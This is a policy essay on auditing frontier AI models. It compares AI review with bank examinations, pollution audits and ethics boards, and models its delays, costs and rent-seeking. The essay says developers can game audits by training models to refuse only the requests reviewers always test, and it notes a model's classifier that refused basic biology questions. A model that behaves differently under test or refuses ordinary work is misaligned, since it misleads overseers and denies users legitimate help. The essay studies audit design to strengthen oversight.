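In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want standard contract terms to stop companies shopping for favourable auditors, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. Several current proposals would let developers choose their own auditors. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, that would make the largest developers hire licensed private verifiers. Under such schemes, the developer would typically select and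 pay the verifier, giving the verifier a financial reason not to be too strict. The White House Accord has the same weakness, since each company hires its own auditor.

Developers can also prepare for tests they know about, for instance by training a model to refuse the requests that reviewers always try. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* lists this overfitting among the limits of audits. If five reviewers use the same public benchmark, a developer can prepare for all of them at once. In Blocki and colleagues' model, the auditor addresses this problem by choosing what to audit at random, with probabilities that still work when the other side knows them.

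In the same model, offenders consider how likely the auditor is to check each target, then choose the one that benefits them most. All five testing bodies look for hacking abilities, but only the developer and UK AISI regularly look for loss of control. The model therefore implies that a developer short of time would do best to cut corners on loss of control, and adding a sixth hacking test would not change that.

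Outright deception is even harder to catch. Brundage and colleagues rank audits in four levels of assurance. They describe the lowest as the peak of current practice and think the top two are not yet feasible. Auditors can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. Reviewers at the lower levels can deter sloppy work, but they are much less likely to deter a developer that is prepared to mislead them.

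If passing a review protects a developer from blame, the review can weaken deterrence. Suppose a careless release has a 10% chance of causing harm, and the resulting lawsuits would cost the developer 12 times its gain. The expected cost is 1.2 times the gain, so the threat of lawsuits deters the release. Now add a reviewer who detects the problem 20% of the time, with a penalty of four times the gain, and let a pass protect the developer from lawsuits. The expected cost falls to 0.8 times the gain, so the careless release becomes profitable. A second independent reviewer would raise the expected cost to 1.44 times the gain, but many weaker forms of legal protection would also restore deterrence without one.

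Connecticut is trying a partial version of this. According to AI Frontiers, its pilot allows the state to approve up to five private verifiers, whose certificates would help companies in court without fully shielding them. The California bill SB 813 proposed a stronger shield for developers that met a private body's standards. Even if approval has no legal effect, a company may take bigger risks with a model that seems safer because several outside teams approved it, which is the overcompensation Sagan described.

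Where review is voluntary, a careless developer can decline it. If declining has no consequences, the developers most likely to fail will stay away, and review will mostly deter companies that were already careful. Customers might distrust a developer that refused, but they can't tell who refused the NSA-led process because the list of participants is secret.

Finally, a developer can use a model internally, to write code or help design the next model, without releasing it and so without much of the review described so far. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover internal use, because a model can do harm without ever reaching a customer. California's law goes some way towards this by requiring large developers to give state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Elsewhere, tougher pre-release review could lead a developer to use a risky model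 privately for longer.

### Bank examiners who take turns

The best data on strict and lenient reviewers of the same companies come from American banks. Under a 1994 law, federal and state examiners take turns inspecting many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) used this rotation as a natural experiment. Because the schedule decided which examiner came next regardless of the bank's condition, a consistent difference between federal and state ratings should come from the examiners.

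Federal and state examiners follow the same rules and rate a bank from 1 (sound) to 5 (in serious trouble). In the study's 2013 manuscript, which covers examinations from 1996 to 2010, federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades and 69% of the severe ones (to 3 or worse), but only 45% of the upgrades. State examiners were therefore partly undoing the federal ratings.

Banks held more capital, reported more bad loans and made lower profits under federal examiners. The effects were small, at 3% to 5% of a bank's normal variation for each extra quarter of federal oversight. Profits and bad loans began to change in the two quarters before the federal examiners arrived. The banks were evidently responding in advance, but Agarwal and colleagues suspect that they were partly putting their accounts in order for the visit.

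Leniency was also associated with worse outcomes. When the gap between a bank's federal and state ratings was one standard deviation wider, the bank was 40% more likely to later get into severe trouble. Agarwal and colleagues do not claim that leniency caused this, and they note that the best rate of bank trouble is probably above zero, since banks have to take some risks.

The start of the rotation comes closest to testing overlap, because federal and state regulators had previously overseen these banks at the same time. Agarwal and colleagues followed the banks for eight quarters before and after the change and compared them with similar national banks and thrifts (savings banks), whose regulators had made no such change. The rotating banks got better ratings, held slightly less capital and reported fewer bad loans. Their costs also fell, which was the purpose of the law. The researchers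 conclude that supervision had become more lenient.

That supports overlap, but less strongly than it first seems. The change also meant that federal examiners came half as often, so the banks may have relaxed because they saw the strict examiner less, rather than because they had lost a second opinion. Either explanation suggests that a lenient second reviewer of AI models does no obvious harm if the strict one still examines every model, but can weaken deterrence if it replaces the strict one.

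State examiners were most lenient when local unemployment was high, and less lenient in states that spent more on training. Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of being hired by them. A national government may likewise go easy on its own AI developers if it wants them to beat foreign ones.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives stronger evidence that better review changes what companies do. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors in the usual system reported 7% of plants exceeding the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

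Over two years, the researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new system and left the rest to choose and pay their own auditors. In the new system, each plant got a randomly assigned auditor, who was paid a fixed fee from a central fund. An independent technical agency then repeated the auditor's measurements at a random sample of the plants, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors in the new system also earned a bonus for accuracy, according to 3ie, an organisation that supports evaluations of development projects.

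Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The limits had not changed, but the plants faced a greater chance that the regulator would learn the truth, and they responded as Becker's model predicts.

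The back-checks were a form of overlap that added fairly little work, because the second team repeated only a sample of the auditors' work. But the experiment cannot show how much the back-checks achieved alone, since the researchers changed the auditors' assignment, pay and supervision together. The regulator could also punish the worst polluters, whereas most AI reviewers are not backed by anyone with such power.

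Pollution is much easier to check than an AI model. A second team can back-check a pollution reading by putting a probe in the same chimney and measuring again. Two competent AI teams may honestly disagree about whether a model is dangerous, so a back-check of an AI audit would have to focus on narrower questions, such as whether the auditor ran the tests it reported and whether the results repeat.

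Gujarat's reforms, apart from the back-checks, would be easy to copy. The Accord's hiring rule is roughly the one that produced the 7% figure. AI companies could instead pay into a common fund and let someone else assign the auditors. With so few qualified firms, the assignment could hardly be random, but a company could at least no longer dismiss an auditor for being strict.

### Paying auditors to catch problems or not to miss them

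*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) presents a mathematical model of how to pay the auditors. Bova et al. (2024) later published a version in a physics journal. The model contains no data about real auditors or AI companies.

In the model, a private regulator first decides whether to spend money on good tests. AI companies see that choice and then decide whether to work safely. The government can pay the regulator in one of two ways. A "bounty" pays only when the regulator catches an unsafe company. A "vigilant" payment goes to every regulator, but the government takes the money back if it learns that the regulator missed unsafe behaviour.

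Bounties for catching careless companies fail to sustain deterrence. If a regulator invests in good tests, the companies notice and behave safely, so the regulator catches nobody and earns no bounty. It then stops investing, and the companies go back to cutting corners. A regulator on a vigilant payment keeps its money when the companies behave safely, so it can afford to keep deterring them.

A vigilant payment works if

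payment > extra cost of good tests ÷ (1 − m²)

where m is the chance that a regulator with poor tests catches an unsafe company. If poor tests catch nobody, the payment only has to exceed the extra cost of good ones. If they catch half, it has to be a third larger than that cost, because a lazy regulator would often keep its money by luck. In Bova and colleagues' main simulation, good tests cost 1, the payment is 1.2 and good tests catch 60% of unsafe companies. Many regulators then choose good tests, but not all. Some grow complacent after a period of good behaviour, and unsafe companies return.

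In the model of one AI system checking another, a larger reward for each catch leads to better behaviour, which suggests almost the opposite policy. The results differ because the two players in that model act without seeing each other's choice, while the companies in Bova and colleagues' model know how good the regulator is before they decide. Developers probably know a good deal about UK AISI or a firm they have hired many times, and much less about the NSA, so bounties might work better for a secretive reviewer than for a familiar one.

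Each company in the model has only one regulator, so the model does not cover overlapping review. But vigilant payments depend on somebody discovering what the regulator missed. A second review of a sample of AI models, much like the back-checks in Gujarat, could do this before a disaster reveals the problem.

AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance, as a different way to make reviewers pay for their misses. An insurer that judged a dangerous model safe would lose its own money, so it would have a reason to test the model properly before setting a price. That could work for frauds and data breaches. But the damage from a pandemic would exceed the insurer's capital many times over, and the insurer may not be careful enough because it can't lose more than that capital.

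## What repeated review costs in time, money and exposure

Every review, even one that finds nothing wrong, takes up the developer's staff time and delays the launch. Sometimes the developer also pays fees, as French companies with two auditors do. The review body uses experts and computing power that it could have used on another model. Customers wait longer for a better product. Everybody also faces a slightly higher risk that the model leaks, because more people have had access to it.

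Delay, spending and exposure grow at different rates as reviewers are added. A fourth reviewer who works at the same time as three others may add only about a week of delay, but still needs a full review's worth of expert time.

### How timing rules set the delay

Suppose three reviews take an average of 30 days each. If they run one after another, they take 90 days. If they all start on the same day, the developer has to wait for the slowest, which in practice takes more than 30 days because some reviews finish early and others run late.

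A simple way to model this is to assume that the reviews are independent and their lengths follow an exponential distribution. A review that has already run for a month is then no closer to finishing than one that started this morning, which is probably too gloomy about real reviewers but keeps the arithmetic easy. The first of the three finishes after 10 days on average, the second 15 days later and the last 30 days after that:

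30 × (1/3 + 1/2 + 1) = 55 days

A single review would run past 60 days about 14% of the time. With three, the chance that at least one does is 35%.

Delays get much longer once reviewers can send the model back. Suppose each one demands a change 20% of the time, and any change means that all three start again, since fixing one problem can cause another. All three pass the model in the same round with probability 0.8³, or 51.2%, so the expected number of rounds is 1/0.8³, about 1.95. The average delay then depends on who has to repeat their work, and when:

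| Rule after a reviewer demands a change | In sequence | In parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever demands one | 90 days | 55 days |
| Only that reviewer checks again | 113 days | 69 days |
| All three restart at once | 143 days | 80 days |
| All three finish the round, then restart | 176 days | 107 days |

The table leaves out the time the developer needs to make the changes. Even without that time, parallel reviews with full restarts can take longer than three reviews done one after another. Under the last rule, five reviewers working in parallel would need about three rounds and 209 days.

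Letting only the reviewer who objected check the model again saves a lot of time, but the fix may have broken something another reviewer already passed. Retraining a model can change almost anything about it. A new filter for hacking requests seems less likely to cause such problems, though after Anthropic replaced Fable 5's classifier, some users complained that the model refused basic biology questions.

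### Delays compared with the pace of releases

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 10 to 14 weeks later. Anthropic released models more often, with Mythos Preview in April, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June, and Claude Opus 5 in July. Computer Weekly reports that Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, called 12 months "equivalent to three generations of frontier AI models", or four months per generation.

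Three reviews in sequence would therefore take about as long as OpenAI took to replace GPT-5.5. If review took 176 days, a model might still be under review when its successor was ready. Customers would get every model late, but new ones would arrive just as often if the reviewers could keep up, because the developer can train the next model while reviewers test the last one.

Five developers have testing agreements with CAISI. If each releases a frontier model every four months, CAISI gets one about every 24 days. A team that needs 20 days per model could keep up if releases were evenly spaced and reviews ran on time, but models arrive in clusters and some reviews overrun, so a queue forms. Under the standard queueing formula for random arrivals and exponentially distributed review times, the average model would wait 100 days for its 20-day review, for a total of 120 days. A second team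 of the same size would cut that total to about 24 days.

Real launches are not random, and CAISI could ask developers for their schedules. But launches do sometimes cluster, as when Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and Opus 5 all came out within two months of each other. A review body with too few staff can therefore delay every developer for months, even if it never demands a change.

### What the reviewers have to spend

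Published figures for CAISI's budget differ mainly because some include a government loan. Congress set aside $10 million for CAISI in 2026, out of $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement work, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts the total at about $15 million because it adds half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. Transformer does the same.

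The British figure is much larger. The AI Security Institute says it has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. The Associated Press puts its budget at eight times CAISI's, which it counts as $10 million, while Transformer puts it at almost six times, counting $15 million for CAISI. The two comparisons are closer than they sound, because they imply about $80 million and $90 million, and £66 million is somewhere in that range.

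Both budgets may grow. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the British institute another £120 million in October without saying over what period. That would raise its annual budget by almost half if spread over four years, or nearly triple it if spent in one. According to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), the White House asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 financial year. IFP puts the request at $27 million, and Transformer reported a House ceiling of $20 million. FedScoop reports that Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who sponsors a bill to give CAISI a legal basis, thinks it probably needs close to $100 million a year.

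None of these sources gives a headcount for CAISI. Transformer says UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. If that means technical staff, CAISI has roughly 30. IFP estimates that one technical post costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people for a year, with nothing left for computing.

CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays an October report that three senior CAISI officials were to move there after coordination problems with the Commerce Department. They may keep working on the same tests, but if they don't, CAISI is too small to replace them easily. UK AISI is much bigger but has also been disrupted. Andy Burnham's government disbanded AISI's parent department, and Tarassenko expected the replacement to need a year to get going.

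Nobody has published what one government evaluation of a frontier model costs or how many staff hours it takes. Anthropic estimates that everyone who tested Fable 5's safeguards spent thousands of hours combined. At IFP's rate of about $175 an hour for expert time, that labour probably cost between a few hundred thousand dollars and two million. Known testing times vary widely. SecureBio had about a week with GPT-5.5, while the private firms that attacked GPT-5.6's safeguards worked for more than a month. The US order allows up to 30 days, but nobody has said how many the NSA uses.

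IFP estimates that a well-equipped CAISI would cost $84 million a year, including $24.6 million for developing tests and standards and $13.7 million for running tests and monitoring the field. Running tests is laborious because testers have to find the set-up that gets the best performance from a model and then read hundreds of pages of its reasoning. But developing tests and standards would still cost nearly twice as much, and IFP expects a good set of tests to last for years.

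A second review body that builds its own tests has to pay most of that development cost again. Borrowing the first body's tests would save money, but it would probably make the second review worse at finding what the first reviewer missed.

### What developers and users lose while they wait

The delay probably costs far more than the testing. Suppose a new model would add 10% to the revenue of a developer that earns $10 billion a year. A month's delay would cost it about $83 million in revenue, almost exactly what IFP thinks a fully equipped CAISI would cost for a year. The 10% is a guess, and no developer has published what a day's delay costs it. But if the guess is even roughly right, hiring enough reviewers to prevent a queue would quickly pay for itself.

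Some of the developer's loss is not a loss to anyone else, because customers keep the money they would have spent or buy from a rival. Users as a whole lose the value the new model would have given them beyond its price, compared with the next best one. That is close to nothing for someone polishing emails, but it could be a great deal for a hospital looking for flaws in its own software before criminals find them.

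The American cyber-defence agency CISA still had no access to Mythos weeks after its first release, according to IFP. Slow review may not have been the reason, but the example shows that cyber defenders can end up waiting for a model. Reviewers hold a model back mainly because it is good at hacking, which is also why defenders want it.

Developers sometimes choose long delays themselves. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reports that Amodei said on 30 November that Anthropic was postponing the next stage of development of its latest model by six weeks to make it safer. Six weeks is not much shorter than the 55 days for three parallel reviews, though Anthropic could end its own pause at any time.

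### The risk of giving more people access

The damage from a leak depends on what the reviewers have. Most use the model through the developer's servers, so someone who stole a tester's password could use it only until the developer noticed. A thief who copied the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would have the model permanently.

Testers often get an unrestricted version of the model, which a criminal would much prefer to the version customers get. The testers' notes are also worth stealing, since a jailbreak that worked before launch may work afterwards.

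Nobody has published how often reviewers leak. If each reviewer had a 1% chance of leaking something serious about each model, the chance of a leak from at least one of five reviewers would be 4.9% for one model and 53% over 15 models in a year. The true risk could be far lower, but even a small risk per review adds up over many reviews.

Access rules also affect total exposure. If each of three teams can use the model only during its own 30-day review, the total is 90 team-days, whether they work in sequence or in parallel. If parallel teams keep their access until the slowest has finished, the average total rises to 165. If three teams working in sequence all have access from the first day to the end, the total is 270. A developer can avoid most of the extra exposure by closing each team's account when the team finishes and reopening it if there is a fix to check.

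Reviewers are also few compared with early customers. Anthropic's original partner list for Mythos Preview had 111 organisations, so three more testing teams would hardly have changed the number of people with access. Reviewers get the version without safeguards, which is a better reason to worry than their number.

Running the tests can be dangerous even if nobody steals anything. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were involved in security incidents during testing in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. A hacking test needs a simulated network that the model can attack but not leave. Each review body that builds its own network adds to the risk that one will not be properly isolated.

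### One study and 43 ethics boards

Medical research offers the best evidence that duplicate review can cost a lot and change little. American hospitals and universities have institutional review boards (IRBs), committees that decide whether a study treats its participants ethically. For decades, a single study run at many hospitals usually needed review by many boards.

*Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Green, Lowery and colleagues, 2006) describes seeking approval for one study at 43 clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The researchers had designed the study to qualify for the quicker review that federal rules allow for low-risk research. Ten sites gave it that review and 31 required a full review. One exempted the study, which the rules did not allow, and one rejected it as too risky.

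Approval took between 52 and 798 days, with a median of 286. Staff spent about 4,680 hours on the ethics process alone, or roughly 109 hours per site.

The study itself barely changed. About 76% of sites asked for at least one resubmission, and 15% asked for three or more, but only 12% required any change of substance or procedure. Most of the other changes were to the wording of the consent form. Twelve sites asked for provisions that directly increased the risk to participants, and two insisted on them.

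If three AI reviewers sent models back as often as those sites did, and every change restarted all three reviews, a model would need about 72 rounds to pass. Nobody would run a system that way, but the example shows why it matters whether a small change in wording restarts the reviews.

*Cost of Institutional Review Board Procedures in Multicenter Observational Research* reports the cost of repeated review for a study of substance abuse treatment. The researchers' own university board had approved the study, and the boards at all eight participating medical centres then reviewed it again. The extra reviews cost $56,191 in 2001 dollars, or 16.8% of the research grant. The boards themselves incurred more than half of that. The nine boards exchanged over 15,000 pages but would not talk to each other directly, so the coordinating staff had to pass messages between them.

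Green and colleagues found "no discernible impact" on the protection of participants. Their evidence is that the procedures never changed much and nobody was harmed, which is fairly weak because a low-risk study would probably have harmed nobody with one board either. They had also been through the process they were criticising, and that shows a little in their account. But the hours and revisions are on record, and it is hard to see them as worthwhile.

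*Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* (Patel, Stevens and Puga, 2013) followed one project through 14 boards, 13 of which reviewed it independently. Approval took only 14 days on average, but local researchers took 45 days to submit the project, possibly because the rules were unclear. An AI developer may likewise spend more time on contracts, secure accounts and paperwork for each new reviewer than on the tests.

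In the United States, the National Institutes of Health began in 2018 to require a single review board for most multi-site studies it funds, and a wider federal rule extended this to most federally supported multi-site research in 2020. The results are much less clear than the original problem, because there seems to be no good national measure of how much time or money the change has saved, or of whether participants are safer or less safe.

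Each hospital still has to agree to rely on the outside board, and has to check local matters such as state law and staff training. Going by Patel and colleagues' figures, the savings might disappoint because a single board would remove most of the separate approvals but not necessarily the six weeks people took to prepare their paperwork.

The comparison with AI is limited because ethics boards read the same documents under the same rules, and most of the studies described here carried little risk. A second AI review is more likely to be worth having than a forty-third ethics board, provided the second team does something different, as UK AISI did with GPT-5.6.

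### When the cost is worth paying

A missed danger could cost far more than all the reviews put together. That is a strong argument for reviewing models, but a weaker one for each additional review. Suppose one more review costs $100 million, nearly all of it from delay, and 5% of models are dangerous. Using the detection rates from the earlier example, the review pays for itself only if a dangerous release would do at least this much harm:

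| Additional review | Extra detection | Harm needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Second, independent | 24 points | $8 billion |
| Third, independent | 9.6 points | $21 billion |
| Second, with the 30% blind spot | 8.6 points | $23 billion |
| Third, with the 30% blind spot | 1.2 points | $163 billion |

A pandemic would meet every threshold in the table, since Covid-19 cost the world trillions of dollars. A wave of ransomware might justify a second review but not a third. The real thresholds are higher than those in the table, which leaves out false alarms and cases where finding a danger doesn't prevent the harm. They would be lower if the extra review ran in parallel and added only a few days.

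The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham told a parliamentary committee in November that there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks that month than in the previous six months combined. He also said there was evidence that attackers had used AI in an attack on Britain's work and pensions ministry that forced some services offline. He didn't identify the models, so we can't know whether a longer review of any of them would have helped.

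Delay can also make a release safer even if the reviewers find nothing, because it gives defenders time to repair their systems. In October 2026, AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that a large share of the web runs on. Governments and companies shut down websites on 22 October while they protected themselves. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* says there were no reports of successful exploitation at that point. A few weeks' private warning might have made these expensive shutdowns unnecessary.

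But if only three testing teams have the model for a month, defenders can't use that time to fix their websites unless someone tells them which flaws the model has found. A staged release to trusted partners can give defenders access or that information while the reviews are still running, so the time for review and the time for fixing flaws can overlap.

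## Multiple vetoes, rent-seeking and agency turf

A body that can hold up a release has bargaining power. It may use that power to make the model safer, or to get something for itself, such as a fee, a bigger role or early use of the model. The second use is rent-seeking, which means gaining money or advantage from a position without adding anything of value. When several bodies can each hold up the same release, their combined demands can exceed what a single body would ask for.

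The law professor Michael Heller saw an extreme case in Moscow after 1990. Many buildings stood empty while traders sold from kiosks in the streets outside. Anyone who wanted to use a building needed permission from several parties, any of whom could refuse.

### What several tolls do to the number of releases

Shleifer and Vishny (1993), in *Corruption*, treat officials who sell permits much like firms that sell goods. Buchanan and Yoon (2000), in *Symmetric Tragedies*, analyze what happens when a user needs every official's permission. In their example, drivers need both a green permit and a red permit to use a car park beside a village, and a different person sells each color.

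To apply this to AI, suppose developers have 100 safe models ready. Releasing them is worth anything from nothing to $100 million each, spread evenly. Let P be the total price of all the approvals, as a fraction of $100 million. Developers release only the models worth more than that, so the share released is

Q = 1 − P

Each body i sets its own price pᵢ to make its takings, pᵢ(1 − P), as large as possible, and treats the other prices as fixed. If it raises its price slightly, it earns a little more on every model still released, but loses pᵢ on each model that the increase keeps off the market. The gain and the loss balance when pᵢ = 1 − P. All n bodies face the same choice, so they all ask the same price p. The total is then np, which gives p = 1 − np, or

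p = 1/(n + 1), P = n/(n + 1), Q = 1/(n + 1)

| Bodies whose approval is needed | Price each one asks | Total price | Models released, out of 100 | Takings of each body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50m | $50m | 50 | $2.5bn |
| 2 | $33m | $67m | 33 | $1.1bn |
| 3 | $25m | $75m | 25 | $0.6bn |
| 5 | $17m | $83m | 17 | $0.3bn |

As the number of bodies grows, each charges less, but the total still rises because a body that raises its price ignores the revenue the others lose. If three bodies set their prices jointly, the combined price would be $50 million and each would collect about $0.8 billion, leaving both them and developers better off. Buchanan and Yoon accept that such a deal would solve the problem, but assume that the parties don't trust each other enough to make one.

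The last column shows one reason agencies fight over turf. When a second agency starts reviewing, the first loses more than half of what it had collected. The second gains $1.1 billion, so it has an incentive to enter even though the two together collect less than the first did alone.

The tolls do not improve safety. Three tolls can block a safe model worth $60 million to its developer while letting through a dangerous one worth $90 million. Even one toll does harm here, whereas in the car park example a single owner's charge is useful because it prevents crowding.

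If a developer needs approval from only one body, a body that asks $30 million loses every applicant to one that asks $29 million, and the price falls towards zero. But a body competing for applicants can cut its safety demands as easily as its price, and developers will go to the most lenient one. In the earlier example, three independent reviewers each have a 60% chance of stopping a dangerous model. If the developer could keep asking until one of them said yes, they would stop the model only 21.6% of the time.

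*The Tragedy of the Anticommons in Knowledge* (2015) calls Buchanan and Yoon's model incorrect even on standard economic assumptions, and their preference for a single owner misleading. The algebra for the toll example is easy to check, so the second objection matters more here. One gatekeeper would charge less than three would together, but it could miss dangers that three would catch.

### Checkpoints on the road to Medan

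The best test of the theory is *The Simple Economics of Extortion* (Olken and Barron, 2009), a study of truck drivers in Indonesia. Surveyors rode along on 304 trips to and from the province of Aceh between November 2005 and July 2006. They did not look like an obvious threat to officials, since drivers usually travel with an assistant, and they saw more than 6,000 illegal payments to police, soldiers and weigh-station staff. Drivers paid about $40 per trip, or 13% of the trip's total cost.

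A typical checkpoint payment was about a dollar, in cash or cigarettes. Officers mentioned a violation in fewer than 0.5% of these transactions, so the payments were much closer to tolls than to bribes for overlooking an offence.

Under a peace agreement, the government then withdrew 31,690 of its 55,480 police and soldiers from Aceh, but left those in the neighbouring province of North Sumatra in place. On one of the two main routes, the number of checkpoints inside Aceh fell from about 30 per trip to 2.5. Officers in North Sumatra started charging the same trucks more. For each 1% fall in the number of checkpoints on the route, the average payment in North Sumatra rose by roughly 0.5% to 0.8%.

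Drivers reported about 90 checkpoints before the withdrawal and met about 18 after it. Using the lowest of their estimates, Olken and Barron calculate that this 80% cut reduced total checkpoint payments by only 51%. Higher charges at the remaining checkpoints offset about 36% of what drivers would otherwise have saved.

The toll model fits the direction of the change well, but not its size. In the model, cutting the number of checkpoints from 90 to 18 lowers the total price from 90/91 of the maximum to 18/19, a fall of only 4%. Real officers were evidently much less greedy than those in the model. Olken and Barron raise the possibility that officers feared a political backlash that would close all the checkpoints. The main results also don't show whether officers set their prices separately or a commander coordinated them, though a comparison of districts within the provinces favours separate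 pricing.

On the route with more checkpoints, payments also rose by about 16% from the start of the trip to the end. A driver who has already paid twenty officers and is nearly home has more to lose by refusing than one who has just set out. A developer is in a similar position if the last reviewer makes a demand after the model is trained and the earlier reviews are finished, a week before launch. Payments on the other route showed no clear pattern, perhaps because officers could not tell which trucks were stopping at cities along the way.

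The trucks may not be typical, because they belonged to firms that had agreed to take part. Surveyors could only ride on trips that took place, so the study can't measure how many trips the payments prevented, which is the loss the toll model is mainly about.

### Opening a business in 85 countries

In *The Regulation of Entry* (2002), Djankov, La Porta and colleagues studied official permissions instead of bribes. They worked out what an ordinary company in each country's largest city had to do in 1999 before it could legally open. Canada required 2 procedures and the Dominican Republic 21, and the average was about 10. The official minimum time ranged from 2 business days in Australia and Canada to 152 in Madagascar. Fees averaged 47% of annual income per person.

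Djankov and colleagues found no pattern of better products or less pollution in countries with more entry procedures, as one would expect if the procedures protected the public. Countries with heavier entry rules had more corruption and larger unofficial economies, and the more democratic countries regulated entry less, even after allowing for income. The researchers conclude that the rules mostly benefit the people who run them, which they call the tollbooth view.

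The data don't quite support that conclusion. Countries differ in many ways, and poor ones might need more checks because their courts and newspapers are weak. Djankov and colleagues mention this objection and rely on the comparison between governments to answer it.

A bigger problem with applying the study to AI is that, of the roughly ten procedures in an average country, only 0.34 concerned health and safety and 0.14 the environment. Most of the rest were registrations, tax forms and general screening, such as proving that the founder had no criminal record. The study is good evidence that governments can pile up useless paperwork, but it provides little evidence about whether a second safety test is useless.

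### From bribes to budgets and early access

None of the accounts of the Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 disputes alleges a bribe. The question is whether agencies that want budgets, influence or early access behave like officers who want small bribes such as cigarettes.

Even honest reviewers who seek no gain for themselves might act like the toll collectors in the toll model in one respect. A reviewer who asks for more testing considers the benefit to its own review, but has little reason to consider how the delay affects everyone else. If three reviewers each ask for two more weeks, the developer loses up to six weeks, even though each request was reasonable on its own.

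Other demands don't add up in the same way. Once a developer has set up early access for one agency, giving it to another costs much less, whereas each officer on the road to Medan demands a separate payment. Buchanan and Yoon also warn that permit officials may not be trying to maximise their takings, and may be allowed to refuse only for a good reason. But they add that a zealot may not accept any compensation, in which case a developer couldn't bargain for approval.

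The n in the formula is also smaller than the number of reviewers, because it counts only the bodies that can hold up a release. That excludes UK AISI and the hired testing firms. The US government clearly can hold up a release, but it is unclear how many separate vetoes it has. The Commerce Department took Fable 5 off the market without review by other agencies, and two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. These offices count as one veto if the White House controls them all, but could count as several if it doesn't. Shleifer and Vishny argue that corruption is worst under weak governments that don't control their agencies.

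Several groups could gain from an added review whether or not it makes anyone safer. An agency with a role in testing has a better claim to staff and money, and sees new models early. To get Fable 5 back on sale, Anthropic promised the government earlier access, computing power and help from its staff. Testers need all of these, so the promises don't prove that anyone was rent-seeking. But early access is worth more to the NSA if it was using Mythos for its own cyberattacks, as press reports claim. Officials who approve lists of early partners can also do favours for developers and for organisations that want to be on the list.

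An auditor paid per review earns more when the rules require more reviews, even if the extra ones find nothing new. If auditors need a licence, those that already have one also gain from keeping new competitors out.

Large developers may gain from a review requirement if it burdens smaller rivals more. Suppose a review costs $20 million in staff time and delay. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 20% for one that earns $100 million, so the larger company might welcome the requirement despite the expense. Djankov and colleagues describe this as the capture theory of regulation, in which an industry's established firms obtain rules that keep competitors out. A threshold that covers only the most capable models would limit the effect, but the American threshold is classified, so a small developer can't easily tell whether it is exempt.

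A company can also use an existing review against a rival. At least five companies besides Amazon called officials about Fable 5 before the government acted. Any of them that sold competing models had a commercial reason to call, and possibly a safety reason too.

### The charge of de facto licensing

On 4 August 2026 the White House briefed selected companies on its framework for reviewing frontier models and told them it would not publish the framework. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" in Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). He predicted it would be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under the Biden administration.

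The government replies that nobody has to take part. The June order explicitly rules out a licensing requirement, and *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) describes the process as voluntary. But Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in the article, objected that secret, voluntary rules were no way to regulate such an important technology.

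Whether the process amounts to a licence depends on what happens to a developer that refuses the reviewers' demands. In the toll model, reviewers can't extract more in total than the developer expects to lose by refusing. The tolls are therefore zero if refusing costs nothing, however many reviewers there are. If refusing costs $10 million, they total at most $10 million, and 90 of the 100 models still go ahead.

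After June, few developers would think refusing carried no risk, because the government had just taken a model off the market and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reserved the right to do it again. Google said on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, according to Forlini. It may have done so because it wanted the government's help, or because it was afraid not to. If a developer openly declined and then released a strong model without trouble, that would be good evidence for the government's side.

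Thierer's complaint about arbitrariness is fair, although he was criticising a framework he had not seen and expected the worst of it. Companies can usually ask for reasons and go to court when they are refused a formal licence. They have much less to appeal against when the objection comes in a phone call about a voluntary process, so an informal veto can be worse for them than a legal one.

Secrecy may also divide the market between companies that were briefed and those that weren't. Semafor reports industry concern that companies left out might not volunteer because they don't know enough about the process. Forlini's sources say some smaller companies attended the briefing alongside the largest developers. Companies that weren't there could still lose business if customers come to expect a government review.

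### Closed and open models

The review reportedly covers only closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, so the burden falls on companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An AFP story on TechCentral.ie lists Meta and Nvidia in the United States, Mistral in France, and DeepSeek and Moonshot in China among the developers of open models.

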